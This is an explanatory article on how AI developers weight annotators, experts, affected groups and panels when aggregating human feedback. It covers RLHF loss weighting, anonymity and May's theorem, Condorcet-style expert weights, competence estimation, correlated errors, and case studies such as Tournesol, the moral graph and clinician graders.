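# Equal and unequal weighting of people in AI aggregation: users, experts, affected groups and representative panels

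## What does counting everyone equally mean when an AI system learns from many people?

A chatbot that serves millions of people behaves in much the same way towards all of them. Its developer therefore has to settle on one answer to questions those people disagree about, such as how blunt the system should be, when it should refuse a request, and how it should handle religion or politics. Developers do this partly by collecting many people's judgments and combining them into one collective result, using a procedure called an aggregation rule. Most aggregation rules let the developer choose a weight for each contributor, which is the number that multiplies that person's judgment before the rule combines it with the rest.

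A developer can give everyone the same weight, or give more weight to experts, people with more at stake, the targets of harmful content, or groups that the sample under-represents. Equal weighting is the usual baseline. But a dataset of human judgments contains comparisons, people and groups, and a rule that weights one of these equally will usually weight the others unequally.

### Where human judgments enter training

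*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model produces pairs of responses to many prompts, and annotators (people a developer pays or invites to rate or compare AI outputs) pick the response they prefer in each pair. The developer then fits a second model, called a reward model, to give responses numerical scores that predict the annotators' choices. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score highly.

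In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. In a separate task, the crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The researchers mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, so the reward model reflected those particular workers' interpretations.

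Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. That is reasonable where people mostly agree. Where they disagree about values, fitting a reward model amounts to holding a vote under an unstated rule. Halpern and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, the model ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting method that here places a response higher the more likely a randomly drawn annotator is to prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. The last training step can enlarge small errors in this count, because a slight difference in reward can shift a large share of the language model's output from one response to another.

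The other method starts from a constitution, a written set of principles that a developer uses to train an AI system. Anthropic researchers introduced it in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The language model drafts an answer, then criticises and revises it several times, each time using a principle from the list. A feedback model then reads some of the principles alongside two answers and estimates which answer fits them better. Developers train the reward model on these estimates, which replaced human comparisons for harmlessness, though people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

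When an AI system learns from a constitution, someone must still decide who has input into the text, as Conitzer and colleagues note. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the same aggregation problem one level up. The finished list of principles can also give concerns unequal weight. If the procedure draws principles at random, a concern that appears in three near-identical principles comes up three times as often as a concern that appears in one.

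### Anonymity and May's theorem

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, has a standard definition of equal treatment. Let a rule f take inputs x₁, …, xₙ from n people and return a result. The rule is anonymous if, for every reordering p of the people,

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x_p(1), …, x_p(n)).

Anonymity in voting means that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots before handing them in. It has nothing to do with secrecy. It rules out dictatorship and any other scheme in which some people's votes count for more than others'.

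Kenneth May showed in 1952 that when there are only two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that satisfies anonymity and two other conditions, neutrality and positive responsiveness. *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2018) states his theorem with votes of +1 for one option, −1 for the other and 0 for indifference. Neutrality means that the rule treats the options alike, so if every voter reverses their vote, the result reverses too. Positive responsiveness means that extra support never hurts an option and that any change of vote breaks a tie.

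In the proof, suppose *a* people vote +1 and *b* people vote −1. Anonymity means the result can depend only on *a* and *b*, not on who cast which vote. If *a* equals *b*, reversing every vote leaves both numbers unchanged, so neutrality forces a tie. If *a* is larger than *b*, start from a tie with *b* votes on each side and the other *a* − *b* supporters indifferent. When those supporters switch to +1, positive responsiveness gives the first option the win.

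The first step of the argument fails without anonymity, the only one of May's three conditions that rules out unequal weights. Suppose three voters have weights of 3, 1 and 1, and the option with more total weight wins. This rule is neutral and positively responsive, but the first voter gets their way whenever they express a preference.

Anonymity does much less to determine the result once there are more than two options. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three alternatives in which three anonymous methods, the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs, each pick a different winner. A developer who promises to count everyone equally has therefore not specified the result, even when everyone's preferences are known.

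May remarked that for his anonymity condition "a more usual label is equality". Bartholdi and colleagues dispute that the two are the same. In their example, nine voters live in three counties of three. Each county elects a representative by majority, and the representatives then decide by majority. Voters 1 to 5 support policy A and voters 6 to 9 support policy B, so A carries the first two counties and wins. If voters 5 and 9 swap votes, the total is still five to four for A, but B carries two counties and wins. The rule violates anonymity because the swap changes the outcome, yet no voter has a special role, since the counties are interchangeable and so are the voters within each one. *Equitable Voting Rules* defines a weaker standard that such rules meet, which requires any two voters to occupy equivalent positions in the system.

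The weaker standard allows a minority to decide the outcome. Under the county rule, about a quarter of the population can do so if they live in the right places. Bartholdi and colleagues construct rules in which roughly 2√n voters out of n are enough, or about 200 people out of 10,000, and they prove that the number can never fall below √n. An AI developer who gives each country or language community an equal say in feedback is using a version of the county rule. *Symmetric majority rules* (2015) contains a related compromise, in which people are interchangeable within a subcommittee but not across subcommittees.

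### Why anonymity may be the wrong test for AI feedback

Conitzer and colleagues doubt that developers should simply carry anonymity over from elections. A developer might want to give more weight to evaluators who have more experience or better ratings. The argument for doing so is strongest where a correct answer exists and expert weights could bring the group closer to it, as when evaluators judge whether a piece of code runs. It is weaker for questions such as how a chatbot should talk about abortion, where experience doesn't obviously entitle anyone to a larger say.

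Their other reason is that evaluators may not judge independently. If some evaluators influence others, five matching judgments may contain little more information than one, but an anonymous rule counts all five in full. Bai and colleagues invited their selected crowdworkers to a Slack channel, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a shared chat room where researchers answered annotators' questions. Such channels help to explain the task, but they also make it possible for annotators to converge on the same judgments. A related problem arises online, where one person can take part under several accounts. A rule that ignores identity altogether would count that person more than once, so a developer who wants to count people equally needs to know at least which judgments came from the same person.

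Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) raise two further objections in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They model an AI system as a function f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ), where X is the user's request and Pᵢ is what stakeholder i wants from the system's output. Their first objection is that a system affects people to different degrees, so some may deserve more consideration than others. One of the paper's examples illustrates this, though they use it for another purpose. A chatbot advises secondary school students on university courses, and its stakeholders are the educational authorities, the parents' associations and eight educational institutions, each of which wants prominence for its own agenda. If each stakeholder gets one vote, the institutions outvote the others eight to two, and the students have no vote because they aren't included as stakeholders.

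An anonymous rule cannot use information about who someone is, but it can still respond to unequal stakes by using how strongly people say they care. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (2025) proves that, with three or more voters, such rules can in some settings produce higher welfare than any rule that uses only which option each person prefers.

The second objection, which is more damaging to anonymity as a test of fairness, is that a system that ignores everybody satisfies it. If f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = f(X), swapping two people's preferences doesn't change the output, because the output doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Bachmann and colleagues add that many current AI systems are close to this, since they have no channel for collective input. May's theorem excludes this case by also requiring positive responsiveness. A rule that always declares a tie is anonymous and neutral,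 but it fails this third condition because it does not respond to votes.

As a first step for AI systems, Bachmann and colleagues propose participation, the requirement that stating a preference must never leave a person worse off than staying silent. This is not enough on its own, because a system that ignores everyone also meets it. Under their more demanding unanimity condition, a system must not produce an outcome if it could produce another that every stakeholder prefers. As a practical check, they suggest comparing the system's output with and without stakeholder input and counting how often the input made the result worse in the stakeholders' own judgment.

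### Equal comparisons, equal people, equal groups

The objections so far concern whether people should count equally. RLHF has a more mundane difficulty, which is that its standard training objective does not count people at all. Write r(preferred) and r(rejected) for the reward model's scores of the two responses in a comparison, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the logistic function, which turns a gap between scores into a probability. If annotator i has weight wᵢ, the weighted loss is

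L = Σᵢ wᵢ × [ Σ over i's comparisons of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) ].

Each term is close to zero when the preferred response scores far higher than the rejected one, and it grows when the scores are in the wrong order. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total.

Setting wᵢ = 1 for everyone gives the standard loss, a plain sum over all comparisons in the dataset. Bai and colleagues treated all comparisons "as binary and of equal weight", after leaving out those in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference. Unequal weights are technically easy to add. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes experiments that weight the training data of reward models to cope with noisy and mixed data.

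Let nᵢ be the number of comparisons that annotator i supplies. Annotator i's total weight in the loss is wᵢ × nᵢ. If wᵢ = 1, this total is nᵢ, so annotators count in proportion to how many comparisons they supply. Setting wᵢ = 1/nᵢ gives every annotator a total weight of 1.

Suppose annotators A, B and C supply 80, 10 and 10 comparisons, each between a concise answer and a detailed one. A always prefers the concise answer, and B and C always prefer the detailed one. The reward model then has to learn only d, the concise answer's score minus the detailed answer's. If the comparisons favouring the concise answer have total weight W₁ and the others have total weight W₂, the loss is smallest when σ(d), the fitted probability that the concise answer wins, equals that answer's share of the weight, W₁/(W₁ + W₂).

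| What counts equally | Weight of each comparison | Share of total weight | Fitted probability for the concise answer | Score gap d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1 for all | A 80%, B 10%, C 10% | 0.80 | +1.39 |
| People | A 1/80, B and C 1/10 | one third each | 0.33 | −0.69 |
| Groups (A alone; B with C) | A 1/80, B and C 1/20 | A 50%, B 25%, C 25% | 0.50 | 0 |

The same hundred comparisons can make the concise answer win, lose or tie, depending on which row of the table is used, and each row can fairly be called "equal". In the first row, A has 80% of the weight but all the power to decide the result, because B and C cannot change which answer scores higher even when they act together.

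The first row also shows that the definition of anonymity is ambiguous. If A and B exchange all their judgments, so that B now has 80 comparisons and A has 10, the loss does not change, and in that sense ordinary RLHF is anonymous. But if A and B exchange opinions while each keeps their own workload, the detailed answer receives 90 of the 100 comparisons and wins, even though one person still likes concise answers and two still like detailed ones. With weights of 1/nᵢ, the result stays the same under this exchange too. The two tests are equivalent in an election because each voter has one ballot, but they can differ here because an annotator can contribute thousands of comparisons.

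The choice between counting every comparison equally and counting every person equally matters more when prolific annotators think differently from the rest. For a simple average, the gap between the two methods equals the covariance between how much people contribute and what they think, divided by the mean number of contributions. If busy and occasional annotators hold the same mix of views, the gap is zero, however unevenly the work is divided. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) averaged a measure over 44 cases, once with every pair of judgments weighted equally and once with every annotator weighted equally, and the results differed by less than one point in each category. Because this was a summary statistic from one dataset and not a trained model, it doesn't show that the gap would be small in datasets where the heaviest contributors have unusual tastes.

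Counting people equally also reduces precision. In the example, each of B's comparisons counts eight times as much as one of A's, so B's mistakes count eight times as much too. The hundred comparisons with these weights are about as precise as 42 equally weighted ones, by the usual survey formula for effective sample size.

Another way to count people is to model each of them separately. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns a small set of shared scoring functions and represents each annotator as a personal mixture of them. Fitting a new annotator then takes very few comparisons. The method produces a complete ranking of the options for each person, and a voting rule can count each ranking once. Some inequality may remain, because the shared functions are fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons, and prolific annotators again contribute more of these.

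Treating groups equally requires deciding which groups to count, and whether each should have the same share of influence or a share that matches its size. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that conventional methods favour widely held opinions, and they propose making a group's influence on the result proportional to its share of the population. Survey researchers pursue a similar aim with post-stratification, which reweights the groups in a sample until their shares match the population's.

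### How concentrated annotation work is

The 80–10–10 split is invented, but published datasets are not far from it. Bai and colleagues reported that their roughly 20 most prolific crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports 169,352 comparisons and 115 annotators in the resulting dataset. If the 80% figure held for the whole dataset, the top 20 supplied an average of around 6,800 comparisons each and the others around 360. The 80% figure and the dataset counts may come from different stages of the project, so these averages are only a rough guide. The public data do not show which annotator made which comparison, so nobody outside Anthropic can compute the true distribution or retrain on that dataset with weights of 1/nᵢ.

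Other projects had a similar pattern. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI system that answered questions using a web browser, five of the 56 contractors provided around half of the data. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), 170 people labelled sentiment and bias in Icelandic blog comments. The mean was 113.7 annotations per person and the median was 27.5, which suggests that a few people contributed far more than the rest.

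*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that a small number of "power users" among the project's more than 13,500 volunteers contributed a significant proportion of the dataset, which likely over-represents those users' values and interests. The project had encouraged volunteers to contribute more with points, levels and daily leaderboards.

Some datasets spread comparisons fairly evenly across annotators. Zhang and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries. The median annotator made 67 and the mean was about 65, so a handful of people cannot be dominating the total. PRISM, an earlier dataset with 1,500 annotators, has a median of 19 and a mean of about 18. In datasets like these, weighting every comparison equally should give fairly similar results to weighting every person equally.

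### Three places where weight enters

A group's total weight is the number of its members the developer recruits, times the number of judgments each member gives, times the weight of each judgment. A formula that weights every judgment equally therefore still gives a group a larger share of the overall weight if the developer recruits more of its members or collects more judgments from each.

Recruitment sets the first weights, because everyone left out gets a weight of zero. The InstructGPT researchers hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test of sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting harmful outputs. Bai and colleagues began with US-based workers and kept those whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied, guessing that people who write well also judge well. Their crowdworkers later agreed with Anthropic's own researchers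 only about 63% of the time. OpenAssistant let anyone contribute, and this also produced a skewed group. In a survey answered by 270 contributors, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26.

Quotas at this stage change how much influence each group has, even if the later count is anonymous. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a population and supports a proposal unanimously, while 40% of everyone else supports it. A panel of 100 people that mirrors the population has 46 supporters, and the proposal fails. If the organiser reserves 30 seats for the minority, the panel has 58 supporters and the proposal passes. Each panel member has one vote in both cases. The organiser may have good reasons for the quota, but it has the same effect as giving the minority's votes more weight, and a reader who checks only the voting rule will miss it.

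The number of judgments each person contributes often depends on how the developer pays. Bai and colleagues found that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk produced data much faster than those on Upwork, where hourly pay was easier to arrange. Mechanical Turk workers produced about 80% of the data. Developers can limit this effect in advance by capping each person's contributions, or correct it afterwards by weighting each judgment from person i by 1/nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of judgments that person gave.

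When several people judge the same pair of responses, a developer can use the majority choice as the label or keep every judgment as a separate training example. Both procedures are anonymous, in that the result does not depend on who gave which judgment. If two of three annotators prefer a response, the majority label records a clear win and drops the third judgment, while separate examples keep the two-to-one split. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments take the majority. But keeping every judgment may not be enough to preserve disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models gave contested pairs score gaps much like those of uncontested pairs, even when trained on every annotator's label. Conitzer and colleagues propose making the aggregation explicit by having a jury rank the responses to each prompt and combining the rankings with a named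 voting rule before the reward model is trained.

Adjusting these three quantities does not help a person whose preferred answer is never among the options. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the output of 21 language models. The models' English responses matched only 41% of the human preferences. The researchers also drew four responses from a single model, as developers commonly do to give annotators a choice. In 60 to 80% of cases, the set contained no response with traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. An annotator who holds such values can have equal weight in the loss and still have no way to express them.

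## When does giving experts more weight make the result more accurate?

When a question has a right answer, such as whether a piece of code runs, a contributor's competence can be defined exactly as the probability that they answer correctly. Mathematicians have worked out which weights make a group right most often, and these weights strongly favour experts. But the result assumes that the developer knows how competent everyone is and that people make their mistakes independently, and AI feedback rarely meets either condition.

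### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest result in this area, published by the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785, supports equal votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes its setup as a majority vote between two options, with simple assumptions about the voters' competence and independence. One option is correct. Each voter picks it with the same probability, which is above one half, and one voter's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. Under these assumptions, a larger group (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as it grows.

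If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 68.3% of the time with five voters, 84.6% with 25 and about 98% with 101. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong at those same rates.

### The best weights for unequal voters

Condorcet assumed that all voters are equally competent. In 1982, Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush asked how a group should decide when its members differ in competence. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) restates their result and gives a short proof. The result assumes that voters err independently, that the two options are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes, and that wrongly choosing either option is equally bad.

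Call the options +1 and −1, and let xᵢ be the vote of person i, who has competence pᵢ. If +1 is correct, the probability of a particular set of votes is the product of pᵢ for everyone who voted +1 and 1 − pᵢ for everyone who voted −1. If −1 is correct, the two factors change places. Dividing the first probability by the second gives

P(votes if +1 is correct) / P(votes if −1 is correct) = Πᵢ (pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))^xᵢ.

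Because the options started out equally likely, this ratio is also the odds that +1 is correct, and the group should choose +1 when the ratio is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the group should choose +1 when

Σᵢ xᵢ × ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) > 0.

This is a weighted majority vote in which person i has the weight ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)). No other rule does better on average, because this one picks the more probable option for every possible set of votes. Machine-learning researchers still use the formula. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025), for example, restates and proves it for combining the predictions of several experts.

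When everyone is equally competent, the weights are equal and the rule becomes Condorcet's simple majority. Someone who guesses at random has a weight of zero, and someone who is wrong more often than right has a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the other option. The weights rise steeply near the top of the scale. They are 0.405 at a competence of 0.6, 1.386 at 0.8, 2.197 at 0.9 and 4.595 at 0.99.

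### One expert and four laypeople

Suppose one expert with a competence of 0.9 and four laypeople with a competence of 0.6 vote on a question. With equal votes, the group is right if the expert and at least two laypeople are right, or if the expert is wrong and at least three laypeople are right. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.8208 + 0.1 × 0.4752, or 78.6%, which is lower than the expert's 90% alone.

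The optimal weights are 2.197 for the expert and 0.405 for each layperson. The four laypeople's weights add up to 1.622, so they can never outvote the expert, and the group is right 90% of the time. Without an expert, a developer would need 41 such laypeople to reach 90% accuracy by majority vote with equal weights.

These results depend on the expert being as accurate as claimed. If the supposed expert is right only 60% of the time, like the other four, deferring to them gives 60% accuracy, while an equally weighted majority vote of all five gives 68.3%. The table also includes an intermediate weight, and its last column shows the expected accuracy for a developer who thinks the two cases are equally likely.

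| Expert's weight (each layperson has 1) | Who decides | Right if the expert is at 0.9 | Right if the expert is at 0.6 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple majority | 78.6% | 68.3% | 73.4% |
| 3 | The expert, unless all four laypeople disagree | 89.0% | 63.6% | 76.3% |
| 5.4 | The expert alone | 90.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |

The intermediate weight captures nearly all of the gain when the expertise is real and loses less when it isn't. The formula also gives this weight when a developer is unsure. If the expert's competence is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.6, the expert is right 75% of the time on average, which corresponds to the weight of about 2.7 laypeople. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) calls the optimal weights problematic in real life and instead studies positive weights with upper and lower limits and some measurement error. Even these weights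 could correct for almost any set of incompetent voters in its model.

The accuracy gained by giving experts more weight depends on how widely competence varies. *Towards Group Learning* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) cites simulations by Baharad and colleagues in which optimal weights did little better than equal ones when competence followed a bell curve, with the difference depending on the curve's spread. A developer whose annotators are about equally good has little reason to weight them differently.

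### Estimating competence

The most direct way to measure competence is to test people on questions with known answers. If a contributor gets k out of m right, the obvious estimate is k/m, but this works badly for short records. Someone who answers five out of five correctly gets an estimated competence of 1 and therefore an infinite weight. A layperson with a true competence of 0.6 will get all five right 7.8% of the time, and among four such laypeople there is a 28% chance that at least one will.

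Berend and Kontorovich show that when the developer has to estimate people's competences, no single rule is best for every possible set of true values. For short records, they analyse the cautious weight k/m − ½, where k is the number of correct answers out of m. This weight cannot exceed one half, so the group cannot take full advantage of one outstanding expert. A Bayesian developer, who starts with a view about which competences are plausible, does have an optimal rule. If every competence from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely at the start, an expert with five correct answers out of five would have an estimated competence of 6/7 and a weight of 1.79, which is high but finite.

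Often there are no known answers, because the developer hired annotators to supply them. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method for this situation in 1979, for errors in patients' medical records. It starts by provisionally treating the majority answer to each question as correct. It then estimates how often each person errs, including which answers they tend to confuse. Next it recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to people with low estimated error rates. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle. Abramowitz and Mattei mention two related methods. One repeatedly reweights people by how often they agree with the majority. The other has experts rate each other's competence and gives more weight to those rated highly by other highly rated experts.

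These methods work because competent people who err independently tend to agree with each other. Abramowitz and Mattei make this precise with a judge who rates each expert by how often the two of them agree. If the judge has competence pⱼ and the expert pₑ, they agree with probability

pⱼpₑ + (1 − pⱼ)(1 − pₑ).

A judge with a competence of 0.6 therefore rates an expert at 0.9 as only 0.58, and an expert at 0.6 as 0.52. Both estimates are far too low, but they rank the experts correctly, which is almost enough to weight them well. In a group with competences of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, equal votes are right 82% of the time, optimal weights 90%, and this judge's weights 89.8%.

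If the judge is wrong more often than right, better experts get lower ratings. A judge with an accuracy of 0.4 rates an expert with an accuracy of 0.9 at 0.42 and one with an accuracy of 0.6 at 0.48. A majority that is reliable overall can still be wrong more often than right on particular kinds of question.

Suppose three generalists and two specialists answer 100 questions. All five answer 80 of them correctly. On the other 20, the specialists are right and the generalists all give the same wrong answer because they share a common misconception. The specialists are therefore 100% accurate and the generalists 80%, but scoring people by their agreement with the majority reverses these figures, because the generalists are always the majority. Repeating the estimation does not help, because it starts with the generalists' answers as the provisional truth and then gives the generalists more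 weight for matching it. Dawid and Skene's model would also rate the generalists' answers as more probable than the correct ones, because they imply that two people, rather than three, made the same 20 mistakes.

To correct this, the developer needs information from outside the answers, such as a few questions of the difficult kind whose answers someone has established independently. Bai and colleagues measured their crowdworkers' agreement with the developer's own staff, but that is not a substitute, because it can't show which side was right when the two disagreed.

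### When people make the same mistakes

Shared mistakes also undermine the theorems, which assume that people err independently. Berend and Kontorovich call this the only truly restrictive assumption behind the optimal weights, because a developer can easily estimate from data how often each option is correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say that real voters "notoriously" violate independence, and they blame this assumption for the misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. From premises they consider defensible, they instead prove that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

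Suppose that everyone has a 70% chance of being right on 80% of questions, but only a 20% chance on the other 20%, which are misleading. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall. A majority vote of five people is right 68.1% of the time, almost the same as before. But a majority vote of 101 people is right only 80% of the time, compared with 98% for independent voters, because it gets nearly every misleading question wrong, and adding another thousand people would not change that.

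A large crowd voting by majority can be less accurate than one person. Suppose each person has a 90% chance of being right on 40% of questions and a 40% chance on the rest, so one person is right 60% of the time on average. The majority of a very large crowd is then right only on the first group, which is 40% of the questions.

Experts have the same problem, and weighting makes it worse. Three experts with accuracy 0.9 have a combined weight of 6.59, so it takes 17 unanimous laypeople with accuracy 0.6 to outvote them. If the three experts learned the same material and always give the same answer, they supply only one expert's worth of evidence, and six unanimous laypeople should be enough. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that independence and competence are in fundamental tension. For example, professional training makes people more accurate by giving them the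 same knowledge, but it also gives them the same blind spots.

### Tournesol's plans for expert votes

Tournesol is an open platform on which volunteers compare YouTube videos, and an algorithm turns the comparisons into public scores for recommending videos. In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) thought it desirable to give experts more voting rights on technical topics such as vaccination and climate change, especially when they judge the reliability of videos in their own field. They linked this idea to Condorcet's jury problem. They also considered giving stronger votes to people from groups under-represented among the volunteers, expecting young, technology-minded men to be over-represented. The two adjustments can conflict, since a young male climate scientist would get more weight for his expertise but less for his demographic group.

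Hoang and colleagues were still investigating both, and did not test whether expert votes made the scores more accurate. The algorithm they were running based weights on other factors. A contributor who had compared a video R times had an influence of R/(R + 3) on its score, so three comparisons gave half the maximum influence and nine gave three quarters. Contributors could also state their confidence in each rating on a scale from 0 to 3, which affected how much the rating counted.

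The largest inequality came from a measure to keep out fake accounts. Only contributors with an email address from a trusted domain, such as that of a Swiss university or the World Health Organization, could affect the public scores. Such an address does not show whether its owner knows the subject of a particular video, though it resembles a credential. By 2023 the developers were assigning voting rights through trusted domains and a network of trust between users, which also helps to show that an account belongs to a real person but not that the person is competent. Tournesol updated its browser extension on May 7, 2026, and used the extension's page to appeal for "a very large panel of citizens" to take part in the research.

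### The moral graph

Expert weights like those Tournesol considered require someone to decide in advance who the experts are. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that this prevents a system from recognising new expertise. Their alternative gives everyone the same opportunity to take part and tries to let expert views rise through participants' comparisons of values.

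The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and asked what a chatbot should consider when it answers one of three contentious questions. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another was from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and the third was about the weapons of the January 6 rioters. A GPT-4 chatbot interviewed each participant and turned the answers into a "values card", a short description of what the person pays attention to when making such a choice.

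GPT-4 then wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one participant's value to another's, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. "Wiser" here means that someone who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one, for instance because the new one clarifies what was important about it. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. What they call the moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

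They ranked the values with PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages. A value scores highly if people judge it wiser than other high-scoring values. Suppose 60 people judge value A wiser than B, and only 10 judge value D wiser than A. A has more votes, but D wins under PageRank because A passes its score on to D.

To test whether this brings out expertise, Klingefjord and colleagues looked for participants in the abortion scenario who said they had had or considered an abortion. The 60 conversations with these participants covered 20 values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of the conversations. As the researchers added more participants' judgments, this value rose to the top of the PageRank ranking, while its position by number of votes fell slightly.

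This evidence is suggestive but thin, since it follows one value in one scenario, and 78% of the conversations with the women whom the study treated as experts produced a different value. Nobody independently checked whether Informed Autonomy leads to better advice. GPT-4 wrote the stories with instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Although 89% of participants agreed that their own value had ended up in a fair position, this measures acceptance rather than accuracy.

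The method is still a real alternative to expert weights. It satisfies anonymity, because the graph would be the same if two participants exchanged all their contributions. How much each judgment matters depends on where it falls in the graph.

### Clinicians as graders

Developers increasingly ask clinicians to judge models' answers, and clinicians often disagree with each other. They do so even though medicine has clearer credentials than abortion advice and should be the strongest case for expert weights in AI feedback. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that physicians' grades differed in 22.5% of cases in HealthBench, a large set of health conversations for testing models. In HealthBench's own check, physicians agreed with each other between 55% and 75% of the time, and GPT-4.1, acting as a grader, agreed with them about as often.

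These figures give a rough estimate of how much a physician's vote should count. Two people who each have competence p and err independently agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If each grade has a correct answer, 75% agreement implies a competence of about 0.85, and 55% agreement implies about 0.66. In the earlier group with four laypeople at 0.6, a physician at 0.85 should decide alone, and a physician at 0.66 should have one vote like everyone else. If physicians share some mistakes, they agree more often than they would if they erred independently, and their true competence is lower than these estimates.

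Agreement was much worse in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026). Three psychiatrists each rated the same 360 model answers about mental health on eight factors, using the same scoring guide. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and near 0 when scores depend little on which answer is being rated. The correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum acceptable level.

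The psychiatrists agreed most about ADHD, where guidelines are less prescriptive, and least about suicide and self-harm, where a developer most needs a reliable answer. Their disagreement was systematic. It ran in one direction 3.5 times as often as in the other, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and in interviews the psychiatrists proved to be using different frameworks. The study concludes that a larger pool of raters would not solve the problem. Three raters are too few to show how a large pool would behave, but the conclusion is plausible, because more raters would make the average steadier without showing whether the strict or the lenient psychiatrists were right.

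Some projects use clinicians to set or check a standard and leave most of the grading to others. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians and language models rated how chatbots responded to users at risk of suicide. In 61 of 1,350 pairs of ratings (4.5%), the clinician saw a high potential for harm and the model did not. The reverse happened in 53 (3.9%). These percentages are low partly because most answers weren't very harmful. The main model judge gave the high-harm rating about 22% of the time. If clinicians gave it about as often, the model missed roughly a fifth of the cases they rated high-harm.

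*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses criteria that psychologists and psychiatrists helped write for judging answers to users with symptoms of psychosis. The people who applied the criteria reached substantial agreement, and the researchers plan to use domain experts as raters in future work. In this approach, expertise determines what the raters look for, while the raters can count equally. Their agreement shows that people can apply the criteria consistently, but it is not evidence that the criteria are correct.

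### Do moral questions have experts?

Everything so far has assumed that the question has a correct answer, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. If a question has no correct answer, nobody has a probability p of answering it correctly, so a developer could not estimate the weight ln(p/(1 − p)) even in principle.

Many questions put to annotators are partly factual and partly moral, and the mathematics separates the two parts. The optimal weights assumed that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If one is worse, the weights stay the same, but the group needs more or less evidence before it chooses a particular option. Suppose two psychiatrists both think there is a 20% chance that an answer would harm a suicidal user. One considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a false alarm, and should flag any answer with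 more than a 10% chance of harm. The other considers it twice as bad, and should flag only answers above 33%. They therefore give this answer opposite ratings, even though they agree on how likely it is to cause harm.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* attributes the disagreement about suicide and self-harm partly to differences of this kind, in how much risk clinicians tolerate and how directive they think a model should be. Medical training is a good reason to give psychiatrists more weight on the 20% chance of harm, but a much weaker one on whether a missed danger is twice or nine times as bad as a false alarm, which patients and their families may be just as well placed to judge. A developer who collects only an overall rating cannot separate the two judgments, so any extra weight for clinicians applies to their tolerance for risk as well as their knowledge. The developer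 could avoid this by asking separately about the chance of harm and how bad each mistake is compared with the other.

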